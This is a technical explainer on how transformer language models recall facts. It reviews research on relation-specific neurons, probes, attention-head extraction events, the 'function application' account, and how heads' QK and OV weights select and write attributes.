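Attention heads can carry a relation to the last token, and MLP neurons may help represent it. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched two Llama 2 models for neurons specific to each of 12 relations. They scored each neuron by how well its activation separates prompts about one relation from prompts about the others, and kept the top 3,000 for each relation. Those 3,000 are about 0.4% of the MLP neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model, and most are in its middle layers.

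The researchers set these neurons to zero and asked about subjects not used in the search. Accuracy fell noticeably for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Accuracy fell to zero only for the countries of landmarks in the larger model. Some relations depend on far fewer neurons than others. Switching off just 50 reduced accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, whereas accuracy on occupations was still about 20% after 50,000 were switched off.

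The sets of neurons for different relations also overlap. Those for a person's mother and father share 2,053 of 3,000 neurons, though this may be partly because the two relations share many subjects in the data. Switching off the neurons for one relation sometimes improved accuracy on another. These results suggest that a relation such as "is owned by" does not have its own separate module.

Liu and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all words in the prompt, so their method does not show whether the neurons work at the last token. Some might respond to particular words, such as "CEO" in a question about chief executives. But the neurons found with English prompts also affected answers in German, Spanish and French, which suggests that at least some respond to more than English words.

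### What a classifier can read at the last token

Another way to look for the relation is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* compares several inputs for such a probe. The model received a sentence with the subject and attribute blanked out, then filled in the blanks. Just before it produced the attribute, the researchers recorded what each attention head added to the last token's vector. The probe chose among five relations after training on five examples of each, so random guessing would be 20% accurate.

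With the separate outputs of all heads, the probe was right in 90 to 91% of cases in three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model. With only what the heads took from the last subject token, accuracy fell to about 65%. Most of the readable information about the relation thus comes from elsewhere in the prompt, as relation propagation would predict. It is not surprising that 65% is still well above chance, because the blanked sentence came first and the subject's vector could already contain the relation. The type of subject is also a clue, since "constellation" is a good guess if the subject is a star.

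On a harder test with 16 relations, the probe's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 67 to 72%. It scored about 99% on constellations, but only 38 to 48% on spouse, mother and child, and 27 to 40% on "part of". The difficult relations tend to have many possible attributes. Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists 88 constellations but more than 1.2 million people as someone's child. Pairs in the difficult relations also tend to be related in more than one way, and a linear probe may struggle to separate these relations if the model represents several at once. Scores were also higher for relations with more similar wording, and the researchers could not separate these explanations.

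A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Training can pick up any pattern that separates the relations, including patterns that no later layer reads. The researchers therefore caution that their attributions explain the probe's decisions, not the model's computation. Showing that the model uses the information requires changing the vector and checking whether the answer changes, as the transplant experiments do. The two kinds of test can also rank relations differently. Constellations are the easiest relation for the probe, but one of the two for which Wang and colleagues' vectors clearly fell short of the full prompt. The comparison is loose because the models and prompts differ, but a vector that clearly identifies the relation may not be enough to recall the attribute.

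## Do attention heads read out the attribute, or only pass the subject on?

By the middle layers, the vector at "by" encodes that the next word should name an owner, and in later layers attention heads at "by" draw on the vector at "Music". Knockout doesn't show what information these heads add. Geva and colleagues argue that they add the attribute, so the attention output at "by" already contains "Apple". *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes a different process, in which the subject's own name appears at the last token and a later MLP layer turns it into the answer, much as a program might apply a function called get_capital to "France".

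The difference affects where the model looks up the fact. If the heads pass on only the name, the model looks up the fact at "by", and the attributes that early layers add at "Music" may play little part in the answer.

### Extraction events

Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the update that attention adds at the last token in each layer. They call it an extraction event if the top token of this update is the token that the model finally predicts:

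$$\arg\max\left(a_N^{\ell} W_U\right) = \arg\max\left(x_N^{L} W_U\right)$$

Here $N$ is the position of the last token, $\ell$ is the layer being tested and $L$ is the final layer. For example, layer 33 would have an extraction event for "Beats Music is owned by" if its attention update gave "Apple" the highest score of the roughly 50,000 tokens. The test for MLP layers is the same, with $m_N^{\ell}$ in place of $a_N^{\ell}$. The table shows the share of prompts with an extraction event in at least one layer.

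| Source of the update | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention, subject tokens blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, non-subject tokens blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| MLP layers | 31.3% | 41.0% |

Attention layers ranked the answer first in more than twice as many GPT-2 XL prompts as MLP layers did. In some of the prompts where an MLP layer did this, an attention layer had already extracted the answer, so the MLP layer may only have repeated it.

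Blocking the subject more than halved the attention rate, as expected if the answer comes from the subject. Blocking the non-subject tokens had a similar effect in GPT-2 XL, which fits the idea that extraction also needs the relation. The non-subject tokens here include the last token itself. When the last token could still attend to itself, the rate in GPT-2 XL was 42.1%.

Even with the subject blocked, 30.2% of prompts had an extraction event, perhaps because relation words can pass on facts about the subject. The first-position effect may also have exaggerated the drop.

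The criterion requires the answer to rank first in the whole vocabulary within a single layer's update, so several layers that each raise "Apple" moderately would not count. But one layer out of 48 is enough, and a tiny update counts as much as a large one. For 32% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, no attention update ranked the answer first, although the model answered all of them correctly.

### Selecting an attribute or copying the most prominent one

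Attention heads promote the answer over many other candidates in the subject's vector. If "Apple" were already the top token at "Music", the heads could produce it just by moving the vector's most prominent content. But Geva and colleagues checked the answer's rank in the subject's vector for every extraction event, and it averaged about 1,000th, compared with first in the attention update.

An average rank can be misleading, because a few subjects with ranks in the tens of thousands would raise it a lot. The subject's vector may also encode the owner clearly but in a form the logit lens can't read, and the heads would then be converting the attribute as well as selecting it. Both possibilities weaken the evidence for selection, but the heads would not simply be copying the subject's top token in either case.

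Another experiment tested whether extraction depends on subject enrichment. The researchers saved the vectors at the subject tokens from an early stage (the embeddings, or layer 1, 5, 10 or 20) and used them in place of the current vectors as input to attention in all later layers. For instance, an attention head in layer 30 would read "Music" as it was in layer 5. The swap reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%. If the heads needed only the subject's name, the early vectors should have worked almost as well.

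The loss seems to come mostly from what the early subject vectors lack, rather than from late heads receiving input unlike the late vectors they normally get. Early vectors at the non-subject positions are just as unlike that normal input, but substituting them reduced extraction less. The extractions that still succeeded are harder to explain. Early layers may already have added enough information, or some heads may supply the attribute from their own weights.

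### From Poland to Warsaw

Merullo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the running vector at the last token, whereas Geva and colleagues had applied it to single updates. In their main example, they give the model France and Paris as a worked example, then ask for the capital of Poland. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, the top token is "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. It is still "Poland" after layer 19's attention update, so that layer's MLP makes the switch. The researchers call the first step, when "Poland" is on top, argument formation, and the switch to "Warsaw" function application. They saw the same switch with capitals, capitalising colour words and past tenses in most of the models they tested, which ranged from 124 million to 176 billion parameters.

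They then inserted the MLP update from the Polish prompt while the model processed a meaningless repeating pattern such as "table mug free China". The pattern makes "China" the expected next word but contains no hint that anyone wants a capital. Replacing the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 with this update raised the right capital from about 10th to about 3rd place on average, and to first place in 21.3% of cases. The replacement had no real effect in about 37% of cases, and it worked less well for capitals in GPT-J.

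The inserted vector came from a prompt about Poland, so it can't have contained "Beijing". What it seems to contain is the step from a country to its capital, which is roughly the same for many countries:

$$u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{Poland}} \approx u_{\text{Beijing}} - u_{\text{China}}$$

Here $u$ is a token's column in the output matrix. Older word-embedding methods such as word2vec are known for the same regularity, which explains the paper's title.

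A shared step like this cannot work well for many subjects with the same answer. Suppose one fixed vector $o$ led from both "Argentina" and "Mexico" to "Spanish". Then $u_{\text{Argentina}} + o$ and $u_{\text{Mexico}} + o$ would both have to lie close to $u_{\text{Spanish}}$, so the vectors for Argentina and Mexico would have to be nearly the same. The same problem applies to Beats Music, because it is one of many things Apple owns.

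Merullo and colleagues did find a difference of this kind. They tested three relations that are not one-to-one (a country's language, a person's nationality and an animal's kind), and in these the subject's name did not rise at the last token before the answer appeared. GPT-2 Medium still answered 71% of the language questions and 73% of the nationality questions correctly, so it must have used another process. Noun plurals, which are one-to-one, also mostly lacked the pattern.

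Their other evidence for the role of MLP layers comes from removing them, starting from the top of the network. Accuracy fell much more when the model had to recall a capital or capitalise a word than when the exact answer was already in the prompt. The result shows that recall needs the upper MLP layers, but those layers might be strengthening or converting an answer that attention has already delivered.

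### Two heads in GPT-2 small

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) looks for the components behind the two steps. Its main model is GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, both numbered from 0. It combines 15 countries with 15 templates to make 225 prompts without worked examples, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". At the last token, the country becomes prominent in layer 9, and its capital overtakes it in layer 10.

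To find the heads responsible, they replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its average over all 225 prompts. This removes whatever the head contributes about the particular country. They measured the effect on the capital's score along the direct path from the head to the output. Head 8 in layer 9 (L9H8) and head 0 in layer 10 (L10H0) had by far the largest positive effects.

Both heads attend mainly to the country. For each prompt, Lv and colleagues compared how much each head attends to the country with how strongly the head's output points towards the country's name in the output matrix. The correlation was 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0. They conclude that the heads pass the country's name to the last token.

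This is good evidence that the heads write the name, but not that they write only the name. If a head's OV matrix extracts both "France" and "Paris", more attention will produce more of both.

L9H8 extracts both the country and its capital. When Lv and colleagues applied the head's OV matrix to the vector at the country and decoded the result, correct capitals were among the top five tokens. Some capitals appeared even when they used the country's raw embedding, before any layer had enriched it. The head's weights therefore contain part of the mapping from countries to capitals, and Lv and colleagues describe it as performing partial function application. L10H0 has no such mapping. It is active on many kinds of task, including prompts about who developed a product, where L9H8 is inactive.

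### Splitting up what an MLP layer adds

Lv and colleagues next tried to explain the MLP layers that follow these heads. They approximated each MLP update at the last token by a linear regression:

$$\tilde{m} = b + \sum_h w_h\,\text{head}_h + w_r\,x$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the layer and $\text{head}_h$ is the output of head $h$. The weights $w_h$ and $w_r$ are single numbers, and the intercept $b$ is a vector. The MLP layer amplifies what head $h$ has written if $w_h$ is positive and cancels part of it if $w_h$ is negative. Replacing the real MLP outputs with these approximations hardly changed the capital's average score (13.08 in one version and 13.15 in the other).

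In layer 9, L9H8 has the highest weight of the 12 heads, at 0.08, while ten of the others have negative weights, as low as −0.64. Lv and colleagues conclude that the MLP layer makes L9H8's output stand out. It does so mostly by cancelling part of other heads' outputs, since a weight of 0.08 strengthens L9H8's output by only 8%.

"Paris" overtakes "France" at the MLP of layer 10. But when the researchers decoded this MLP's update on its own, both words had a probability of about zero. The update is almost perpendicular to the output columns for both words, yet adding it to the residual stream reverses their order. To see how, the researchers projected the intercept $b$ onto the plane that contains the two columns. In that plane, $b$ points from the country towards the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946. The update as a whole has a similarity of only 0.361, which a random direction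 in a plane would exceed more than a third of the time.

They interpret the intercept as the function that turns a country into its capital. However, the regression uses the same $b$ for all 225 prompts, so $b$ can favour capitals over countries in general but not Paris over Tokyo. The information that singles out Paris must come from the rest of the residual stream. It might follow from the country's name through the shared step that Merullo and colleagues describe, or L9H8 might have written it directly. Either way, this MLP layer doesn't seem to work as a table of countries and their capitals.

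In both 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 tested, the intercepts of two MLP layers also point from country to capital. OPT-1.3B is an exception. On a prompt about England, the intercept of the relevant MLP layer points from "England" towards "not", as in "the capital of England is not". Its similarity to that direction is 0.778, compared with only 0.1 for the direction from "England" to "London".

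### How far the two accounts conflict

Some of the disagreement arises because Geva and colleagues decoded the attention update, while Merullo and colleagues decoded the running vector after the update was added. Suppose the running vector at the last token gives "Poland" a score of 10 and "Warsaw" a score of 4, and an attention update adds 1 to "Poland" and 3 to "Warsaw". "Warsaw" scores highest in the update, so Geva and colleagues would record an extraction event. Merullo and colleagues would still see "Poland" on top, by 11 to 7, and would credit an MLP layer if it later reversed the order. These numbers are invented, but a single head can raise both the name and the answer, as L9H8 does.

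The logit lens also detects only information that is already in output form. The MLP of layer 10 in GPT-2 small would not count as an extraction event, even though the answer becomes the top prediction there. The 31.3% for MLP layers in GPT-2 XL may therefore understate their role. The lens could also miss an attribute that attention delivers in some other form, so 68.2% and 31.3% can't be treated as the relative contributions of attention and MLP layers.

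The choice of relations explains more of the difference between the two results. Merullo and colleagues based their argument on one-to-one relations. Geva and colleagues used CounterFact, which includes prompts such as "Siemiatycze is located in the country of" and "The headquarter of WWE is in", where many subjects share an answer. Merullo and colleagues did not find the crossover from name to answer in the many-to-one relations they tried, and attribute extraction is the obvious candidate for what happens there instead.

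Merullo and colleagues suggest a way to combine the accounts. When subject enrichment is not possible, heads might copy the plain subject, and the model would have to apply the relation afterwards. This is plausible for a subject that the early layers do little with, but it is unclear why enrichment would fail for a country as familiar as Poland.

### Results from the same prompts

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) decoded attention and MLP updates on the same prompts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The prompts asked for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. Yan and Jia kept only lists in which all three answers were correct.

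In the middle layers, attention mainly raised the score of the subject's name. It also raised the answers' scores slightly around layer 25, but the MLP layers raised them far more. When Yan and Jia stopped the last token from attending to the subject, the MLP layers gave the answers lower scores, so these layers evidently use what attention brings from the subject.

This supports argument passing, even in relations where Merullo and colleagues would not have expected it. A single shared step can't lead from one country to several cities, so the MLP layers here must do more than add a fixed vector. Attention clearly raised the answers for cities, but much less for songs and films. Part of this difference may be due to measuring only the first token of each answer. The first token of a city's name often identifies the city, but "Shape" is a poor indicator of the song "Shape of You". Yan and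 Jia also acknowledge that they can't distinguish an MLP layer that recalls an answer from one that amplifies an answer already in the residual stream.

Lu and colleagues measured extraction events for both components in Llama-3.2-3B, counting only the first layer where each produced the answer. On English prompts, attention in layer 15 was especially important. Before the answer ranked first at the last token, the top word was often the relation word or a synonym, such as "religion" for the prompt "The official religion in Thailand is". At layer 16, such a word ranked first in 43% of the English prompts. This fits the account of Geva and colleagues, in which the last token first holds a request, better than one in which it first holds the name "Thailand".

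Lu and colleagues posed the same questions in five other languages and found what looks like a combination of the two processes. The English answer tended to lead at the last token around layer 21, and MLP layers 22 to 27 then converted it into the language of the prompt. These late MLP layers apply something like a function, but to an attribute that the model has already recalled. In patching tests on late layers, restoring an MLP output recovered 9.8% of the lost probability on average, compared with 2.7% for attention. The conversion can fail even when recall succeeds. In 21.7% of the wrong answers, the model had the correct English word at layer 21 but didn't produce its translation.

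Model families may also differ. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports experiments that disabled attention or MLP outputs in several families. Recall depended mainly on MLP layers in Llama models and on early attention layers in Qwen models. Neither the number of heads nor the type of attention explained the difference. Disabling a component shows that recall needs it, but not why. An early attention layer might matter because it assembles the subject's name, well before any head reads out an attribute.

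### Attention could also pass on all the attributes

Attention could also copy all of the subject's attributes to the last token and leave an MLP layer to select the right one. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove that a single-layer transformer can work this way. In their construction, a subject's embedding consists of one block per relation, and each block encodes the subject's attribute for that relation. An MLP then passes on only the block for the requested relation. They also prove that attention can recall the fact without an MLP if the model has one head per relation. So a subject vector that encodes many attributes doesn't by itself imply that attention heads select among them.

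When Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on artificial facts, the MLP learned to be the selector. To check that it had not memorised the facts, they froze it and gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded a different set of facts. The MLP retrieved the new facts correctly without further training.

In these small models, a single head can copy the entire subject vector, but a head in GPT-2 XL can carry only 64 of 1,600 dimensions, so passing on every attribute of Beats Music would take many heads. This is some reason to expect a real language model to select the relevant attribute earlier, when attention reads the subject.

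## How do a head's weights decide where it looks and what it writes?

If attention selects the owner of Beats Music as it reads the subject, the selection must come from the weights of individual heads. An extraction head computes a query by multiplying the vector at the last token, "by", with one set of weights, and a key by multiplying the vector at "Music" with another. The QK matrix combines the two sets of weights. In the upper layers, the query can carry the relation and the key can carry the enriched subject.

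### One head with invented numbers

Suppose that each vector is a sum of labelled directions, which researchers call features, and that a head can attend to three positions. The subject is "France", and its enriched vector is 2 country + 3 Paris + 2 French. The prompt asks for the capital, so the vector at the last token is 2 asks-capital. The QK matrix links asks-capital to country with a weight of 1.5 and has no other links. In general, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

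$$s = \sum_{p}\sum_{q} a_p\, w_{pq}\, b_q$$

Here $a_p$ is the amount of feature $p$ at the last token, $b_q$ is the amount of feature $q$ at the subject, and $w_{pq}$ is the weight that links them. Only one pair matters in this example, so the score is 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6. (For simplicity, the example leaves out the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$.) The other two positions score 0, and the softmax gives the subject an attention weight of

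$$\alpha = \frac{e^{6}}{e^{6} + e^{0} + e^{0}} \approx 0.995$$

The OV matrix has a gain of 1 for Paris, 0.1 for French and 0 for country. The head therefore writes 0.995 × 3 × 1 ≈ 2.99 Paris and 0.995 × 2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.20 French.

Without the relation at the last token, all three positions score 0, attention to the subject falls to one third, and the head writes 1.0 Paris and 0.07 French. The relation triples the head's output but leaves the ratio of Paris to French at 15 to 1. A question about the language of France would not change the ratio either, so the answer "French" would have to come from another head or a later layer.

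One third is a lot of attention for a head when it has no relevant function. Real heads often attend by default to one place, such as the first position of the prompt. Suppose one of the two other positions always scores 4 and contains nothing that the OV matrix passes on.

| Case | Attention to subject | Paris written | French written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital asked, no default position | 0.995 | 2.99 | 0.20 |
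| Relation removed, no default position | 0.333 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Capital asked, default position scores 4 | 0.879 | 2.64 | 0.18 |
| Relation removed, default position scores 4 | 0.018 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

When the head has a default position, the relation changes its output by a factor of about 50 instead of 3. So how selective a head is depends partly on what else it can attend to.

The QK link in this example goes to country rather than to Paris, so one link works for every country and the model doesn't need a separate link to each capital. However, the head also attends to countries whose vectors contain no capital.

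### Selecting through the query, through the key, or not at all

The invented head is selective through its query, because the relation at the last token determines whether the head attends to France. Chughtai and colleagues found a real example in Pythia-2.8b, where head 2 in layer 17 (L17H2) attends more to Michael Jordan when the requested attribute is a country or a city than when it is something else. Ravfogel and colleagues use the same design in their one-head-per-relation construction, where each head attends to the subject if the prompt contains that head's relation and to the relation token otherwise. The QK matrix for this needs only one dimension.

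A head can also be selective through its key. Suppose the query contains a constant 1 for every prompt, and the QK matrix links that constant to basketball with a weight of 3. If Michael Jordan's vector has a basketball component of 2, the score is 6 whether the prompt is about his sport or his country. David Beckham's vector has no basketball component, so the score is 0. Chughtai and colleagues describe a head much like this, L22H17. It attends strongly to basketball players whatever the relation, attends less to other athletes, and writes words about basketball but not about other sports.

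Some heads attend to the subject in almost any factual prompt, so any selectivity they have must come from the OV matrix, which limits the kinds of attribute they can write.

Selection through the query best fits the three-stage account, but Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of instances, all involving countries, and judged it relatively unimportant in their examples. Several other heads attended to the subject by varying amounts, but the researchers couldn't interpret the variation. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) studies models trained on templated texts about individuals and describes a final attention layer that does select information by the type of attribute requested. Training on an artificial dataset with a fixed list of attributes favors such a layer more than training on ordinary text does, so this is weak evidence about Pythia or GPT-2.

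### Which features make up the score

Researchers don't know a real model's features in advance, so they have to find them. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They found its features with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then expanded the attention score into terms for pairs of features, as in the formula above, and listed the largest terms.

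Their closest case to factual recall is the French prompt 'Le contraire de "petit" est "', which asks for the opposite of "small" and which the model completes with "grand" ("large"). A small set of heads turns features for "small" into features for "large", and "opposite" features in the query contribute to these heads' attention scores. Suppressing the "opposite" features in the query made the model produce synonyms of "small", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features in the key had a similar but weaker effect. The relation here is "opposite of", so these heads do depend on the relation through their queries.

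The same head can combine several kinds of selection. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, a constant part of the query gave the relevant heads a general tendency to attend to the correct answer. They attended to it more strongly when the query also indicated that the model had to choose an option. In another prompt, about an aunt called Mary Sue, one pair of features linked "Mary" to the token after "Mary", a separate pair linked names of relatives to each other, and the two contributions added up.

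This method explains scores, but attention weights also depend on the scores of all other positions. Explaining why a head attends to France may therefore require knowing why it does not attend elsewhere, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features responsible. Their interventions also had to change many heads at once, 3 to 10% of all heads for one prompt. They suspect that later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending. When they froze the attention of the heads they weren't altering, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

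### How many dimensions does a category take?

The example above links a request to a category with a single number. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) found links nearly this simple in heads of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that pick items from a list. If the prompt lists fruits, animals and vehicles and then asks for the fruits, such a head attends from the last token to the fruits.

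For each category, they compared the query $q$ with the keys $k$ of matching and non-matching items:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q^{\top} k \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q^{\top} k \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

Each product $q^{\top}k$ is a table that pairs every dimension of the query with every dimension of the key. Subtracting one group's average table from the other's removes whatever the two groups of items have in common. For fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, one pair of directions per category was enough to reproduce almost all of the difference.

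To test whether the model uses these directions, they swapped this five-dimensional part of the key between an item of the requested category and another item. Attention shifted towards the other item, much more than after a swap in five random dimensions, but not completely. The head therefore also uses features that the method missed. The method finds only the categories a researcher thinks of in advance. Lee and colleagues also show in small trained heads that features begin to share dimensions when there are too many to fit.

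These prompts already contain the items, so the heads only have to recall each item's category. A recall head could use the same arrangement, with a request for a capital in the query and the category "country" in the key, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

Single heads may not be the right unit to study. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, chosen so that the model needs only a few for any given input. The pieces in attention layers usually span several heads. For instance, one piece of the query weights is active on certain forms of the verb "to be", and together with one piece of the key weights it detects "it" followed by such a verb. If larger models work similarly, researchers who study one head at a time could mistake fragments of one mechanism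 for separate mechanisms.

### What the OV matrix can read

The OV matrix is the product of two smaller matrices, which in GPT-2 XL pass the subject's vector through only 64 dimensions. One can therefore write it as a sum of 64 terms:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{r=1}^{64} \sigma_r\, u_r^{\top} v_r$$

The head measures how much of direction $u_r$ the subject's vector contains, multiplies the result by the gain $\sigma_r$ and writes that amount of direction $v_r$. Any part of the subject's vector that is perpendicular to all 64 reading directions has no effect on what the head writes. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) applies this decomposition to heads that support factual answers in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, and translates the directions into vocabulary tokens to see what each head handles.

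Chughtai and colleagues tested directly what some heads in Pythia-2.8b can read. They took the enriched vector at the last subject token, applied one head's OV matrix as though the head gave the subject all its attention, and decoded the result. The table shows some of the top tokens for three heads. A dash means no token reached 1%.

| Subject | L21H9 | L17H2 | L17H17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball, shooting | USA, America, Chicago | Jordan, Nile |
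| Stephen Hawking | – | England, Britain, London | – |
| The Colosseum | fight | Italy, Rome, Roman | Italy, Italian, Rome |

L21H9 deals with sports and produces nothing for a physicist. L17H2 deals with places, a category broader than any one relation, and writes countries, cities and nationalities together. Chughtai and colleagues often found that one head handles closely related attributes, such as "France" and "Paris" or "basketball" and "NBA". They suspect that the model stores these in overlapping directions, which a linear map couldn't fully separate. This is why the invented head has a small gain for French rather than zero.

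Such heads also produce wrong attributes. For the Eiffel Tower, L17H2 gives "Paris" and "France" but also "London", so other components have to keep "London" from becoming the answer.

If different heads handle different kinds of attribute, the pattern of outputs across heads should reveal what the prompt asks for. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* reports a result consistent with this. A probe on separate head outputs identified the relation in 90 to 91% of cases, compared with 75 to 87% for a probe on the undivided vector. Part of the gap could arise because separate outputs give a probe many more numbers to use.

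### Reading facts from the weights

The experiment with Michael Jordan requires running the model to get his enriched vector. Geva and colleagues instead tried to read facts from the weights alone. They placed a head's OV matrix between two copies of the embedding matrix $E$, which has one row per token:

$$G = E\, W_{OV}\, E^{\top}$$

The result is a table of about 50,000 by 50,000 scores. The entry in the "iPod" row and "Apple" column shows how much the head would promote "Apple" if it attended to the bare embedding of "iPod".

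In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer was among the ten highest entries in the head's rows for the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 of the model's 1,200 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. For example, head 3 in layer 37 maps "iPod" to "Macintosh", "Mac", "Apple" and "MacBook", among others.

Seven heads in GPT-2 XL extracted the answer for at least 10% of the prompts. Their strongest mappings include hundreds of associations, and Geva and colleagues call these heads knowledge hubs. One head maps "Blackhawks" to "Chicago" and "Minneapolis" to "Minnesota". Another maps "Korean" to "Seoul" and "Norwegian" to "Oslo". A third maps parts of names to places and nationalities, such as "Sven" to "Swedish" and "stadt" to "Germany".

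The test's main weakness is that extraction heads never receive bare embeddings. By layer 37, dozens of updates have changed the vector at "iPod", and the head may respond to what those updates added. For example, a head may extract "Apple" from the enriched vector of Beats Music although neither "Beats" nor "Music" maps to "Apple" in its weights. This case would be among the 70% of events that failed the test in GPT-2 XL. Conversely, a mapping in the weights may play no part in a prediction, because the head doesn't attend to the subject or because enrichment has changed the vector too much. Passing the test therefore shows only that a head could have produced the answer from the name alone.

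### Testing the mappings in six models

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned this idea into a general method called MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS). They use the model's output matrix $W_U$ on the right-hand side, since many models have separate matrices for reading and predicting tokens:

$$M = E\, W_{OV}\, W_U$$

Instead of looking at one fact at a time, they ask how well a head covers a whole relation. For the relation from countries to capitals, they collect pairs such as France and Paris, and compute the share of pairs in which the capital is among the top $k$ entries in the country's row:

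$$\phi = \frac{\text{number of pairs with the target in the top } k}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

For most relations $k$ is 10, or 25 in the Llama models, whose vocabulary is larger. A head counts as implementing a relation if $\phi$ is at least 15%. Elhelo and Geva chose this threshold after comparing real heads with randomly initialised ones. At this threshold, a head can count as implementing the relation from countries to capitals while missing most capitals.

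Elhelo and Geva applied MAPS to 20 relations, ranging from facts and translations to grammar and simple copying, in GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. To check the scores against the heads' behavior, they ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and tested whether "London" was among the top tokens in each head's output. Across the heads of Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the score from the weights and the score from the outputs was 0.85 for capitals. For most relations it was between 0.71 and 0.95 when the head attended only to the subject. It was only 0.46 for the relation between products and companies, the closest of the 20 to "Beats Music is owned by Apple".

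They also removed heads and measured the effect on the model's answers. In Pythia 12B, they zeroed up to 150 heads, about a tenth of the total, starting with those that scored highest for a relation. For comparison, they removed the same number of other heads chosen at random. The last column shows accuracy on tasks that involve other relations.

| Relation | Intact model | Its heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after |
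|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
| Country to language | 100% | 8% | 96% | 89%, 89% |
| Object to broader category | 78% | 39% | 68% | 90%, 87% |

The damage is large and specific to the relation, so the weights can be used to identify heads that matter for it. Accuracy often fell less in the Llama models, but for nine of 11 relations it still fell more than in the comparisons.

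A mapping from "France" to "Paris" involves single tokens, but many subjects have several. For 11 relations, Elhelo and Geva repeated the check with multi-token names in GPT-2 XL and the two Pythia models. In 53 of 64 combinations, the correlation stayed within 0.05 of the single-token result or rose. In the others, it fell by at most 0.13 and remained at 0.63 or higher. This weakens the objection about enriched vectors, at least for the relations they tested, but doesn't remove it, because a correlation across heads can be high even if a head fails on many particular subjects.

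MAPS found heads for these relations mainly in the middle and upper layers. Many heads implement the same relation to different degrees, and many implement more than one. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the heads with an identified function cover several of the four broad categories of relation, compared with 11% in Llama 3.1 70B. Between 20 and 36% implement at least one relation in reverse, for example by lowering the capital's score when they read the country. In the Llama 3.1 models, heads that share key and value weights often implement the same relation.

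Because MAPS considers only the OV matrix, it doesn't show when a head attends to the subject. It also leaves out the bias terms and can only describe relations between single tokens. An analysis that starts from a list of relations may also miss much of what a head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked at heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku on ordinary text and found that their behaviour rarely matches what one would infer from a narrow task. The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions had no such questions among the texts on which it was most active. It seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant. Its OV matrix did the same copying in every example they examined, while the features that matched in the QK matrix varied.

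### Does the head store the fact or translate it?

Geva and colleagues conclude from their mappings that attention parameters encode factual associations, contrary to the common view that MLP layers hold them. But a mapping from "iPod" to "Apple" has two possible interpretations. The head may store the association, so that it can produce "Apple" from a vector that contains only the identity of "iPod". Or the vector may already contain Apple in some form, and the head only translates it into the form that the output layer reads. The invented head translates, because France's vector has a Paris component of 3 before the head acts. A head that stored the capital would instead link France's identity to Paris.

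Vocabulary projection can't settle this, because embeddings already contain some facts. Training tends to give related words similar embeddings, and in GPT-2 XL a subject's best single token has an attributes rate of 19.3%. If the embedding of "France" contains some information about Paris, a head that only translates will also show a mapping from "France" to "Paris". Removing heads doesn't settle it either, since the model would lose the answer in both cases.

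An OV matrix in GPT-2 XL is the product of two matrices with about 205,000 parameters in total. That is plenty of room for a few hundred associations, so lack of space is not a good argument against storage. Translation still takes far less space. In the construction of Ravfogel and colleagues, where the heads only translate, the dimension a head needs for its output grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects.

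A better argument against storage is that the OV matrix is linear. Suppose the vector at "Jordan" contained only a sum of features for "Michael" and "Jordan". The head would write whatever it writes for any Michael plus whatever it writes for any Jordan. Unlike the neuron in Sanderson and Sun's example, it could not respond to the combination. For a head to write "basketball" for this player, an earlier layer must have added something that represents the whole name or the sport. L17H17, one of the heads that normally help to name a subject's country, illustrates the problem. For Michael Jordan it gives "Jordan" and "Nile", as though the surname were the country.

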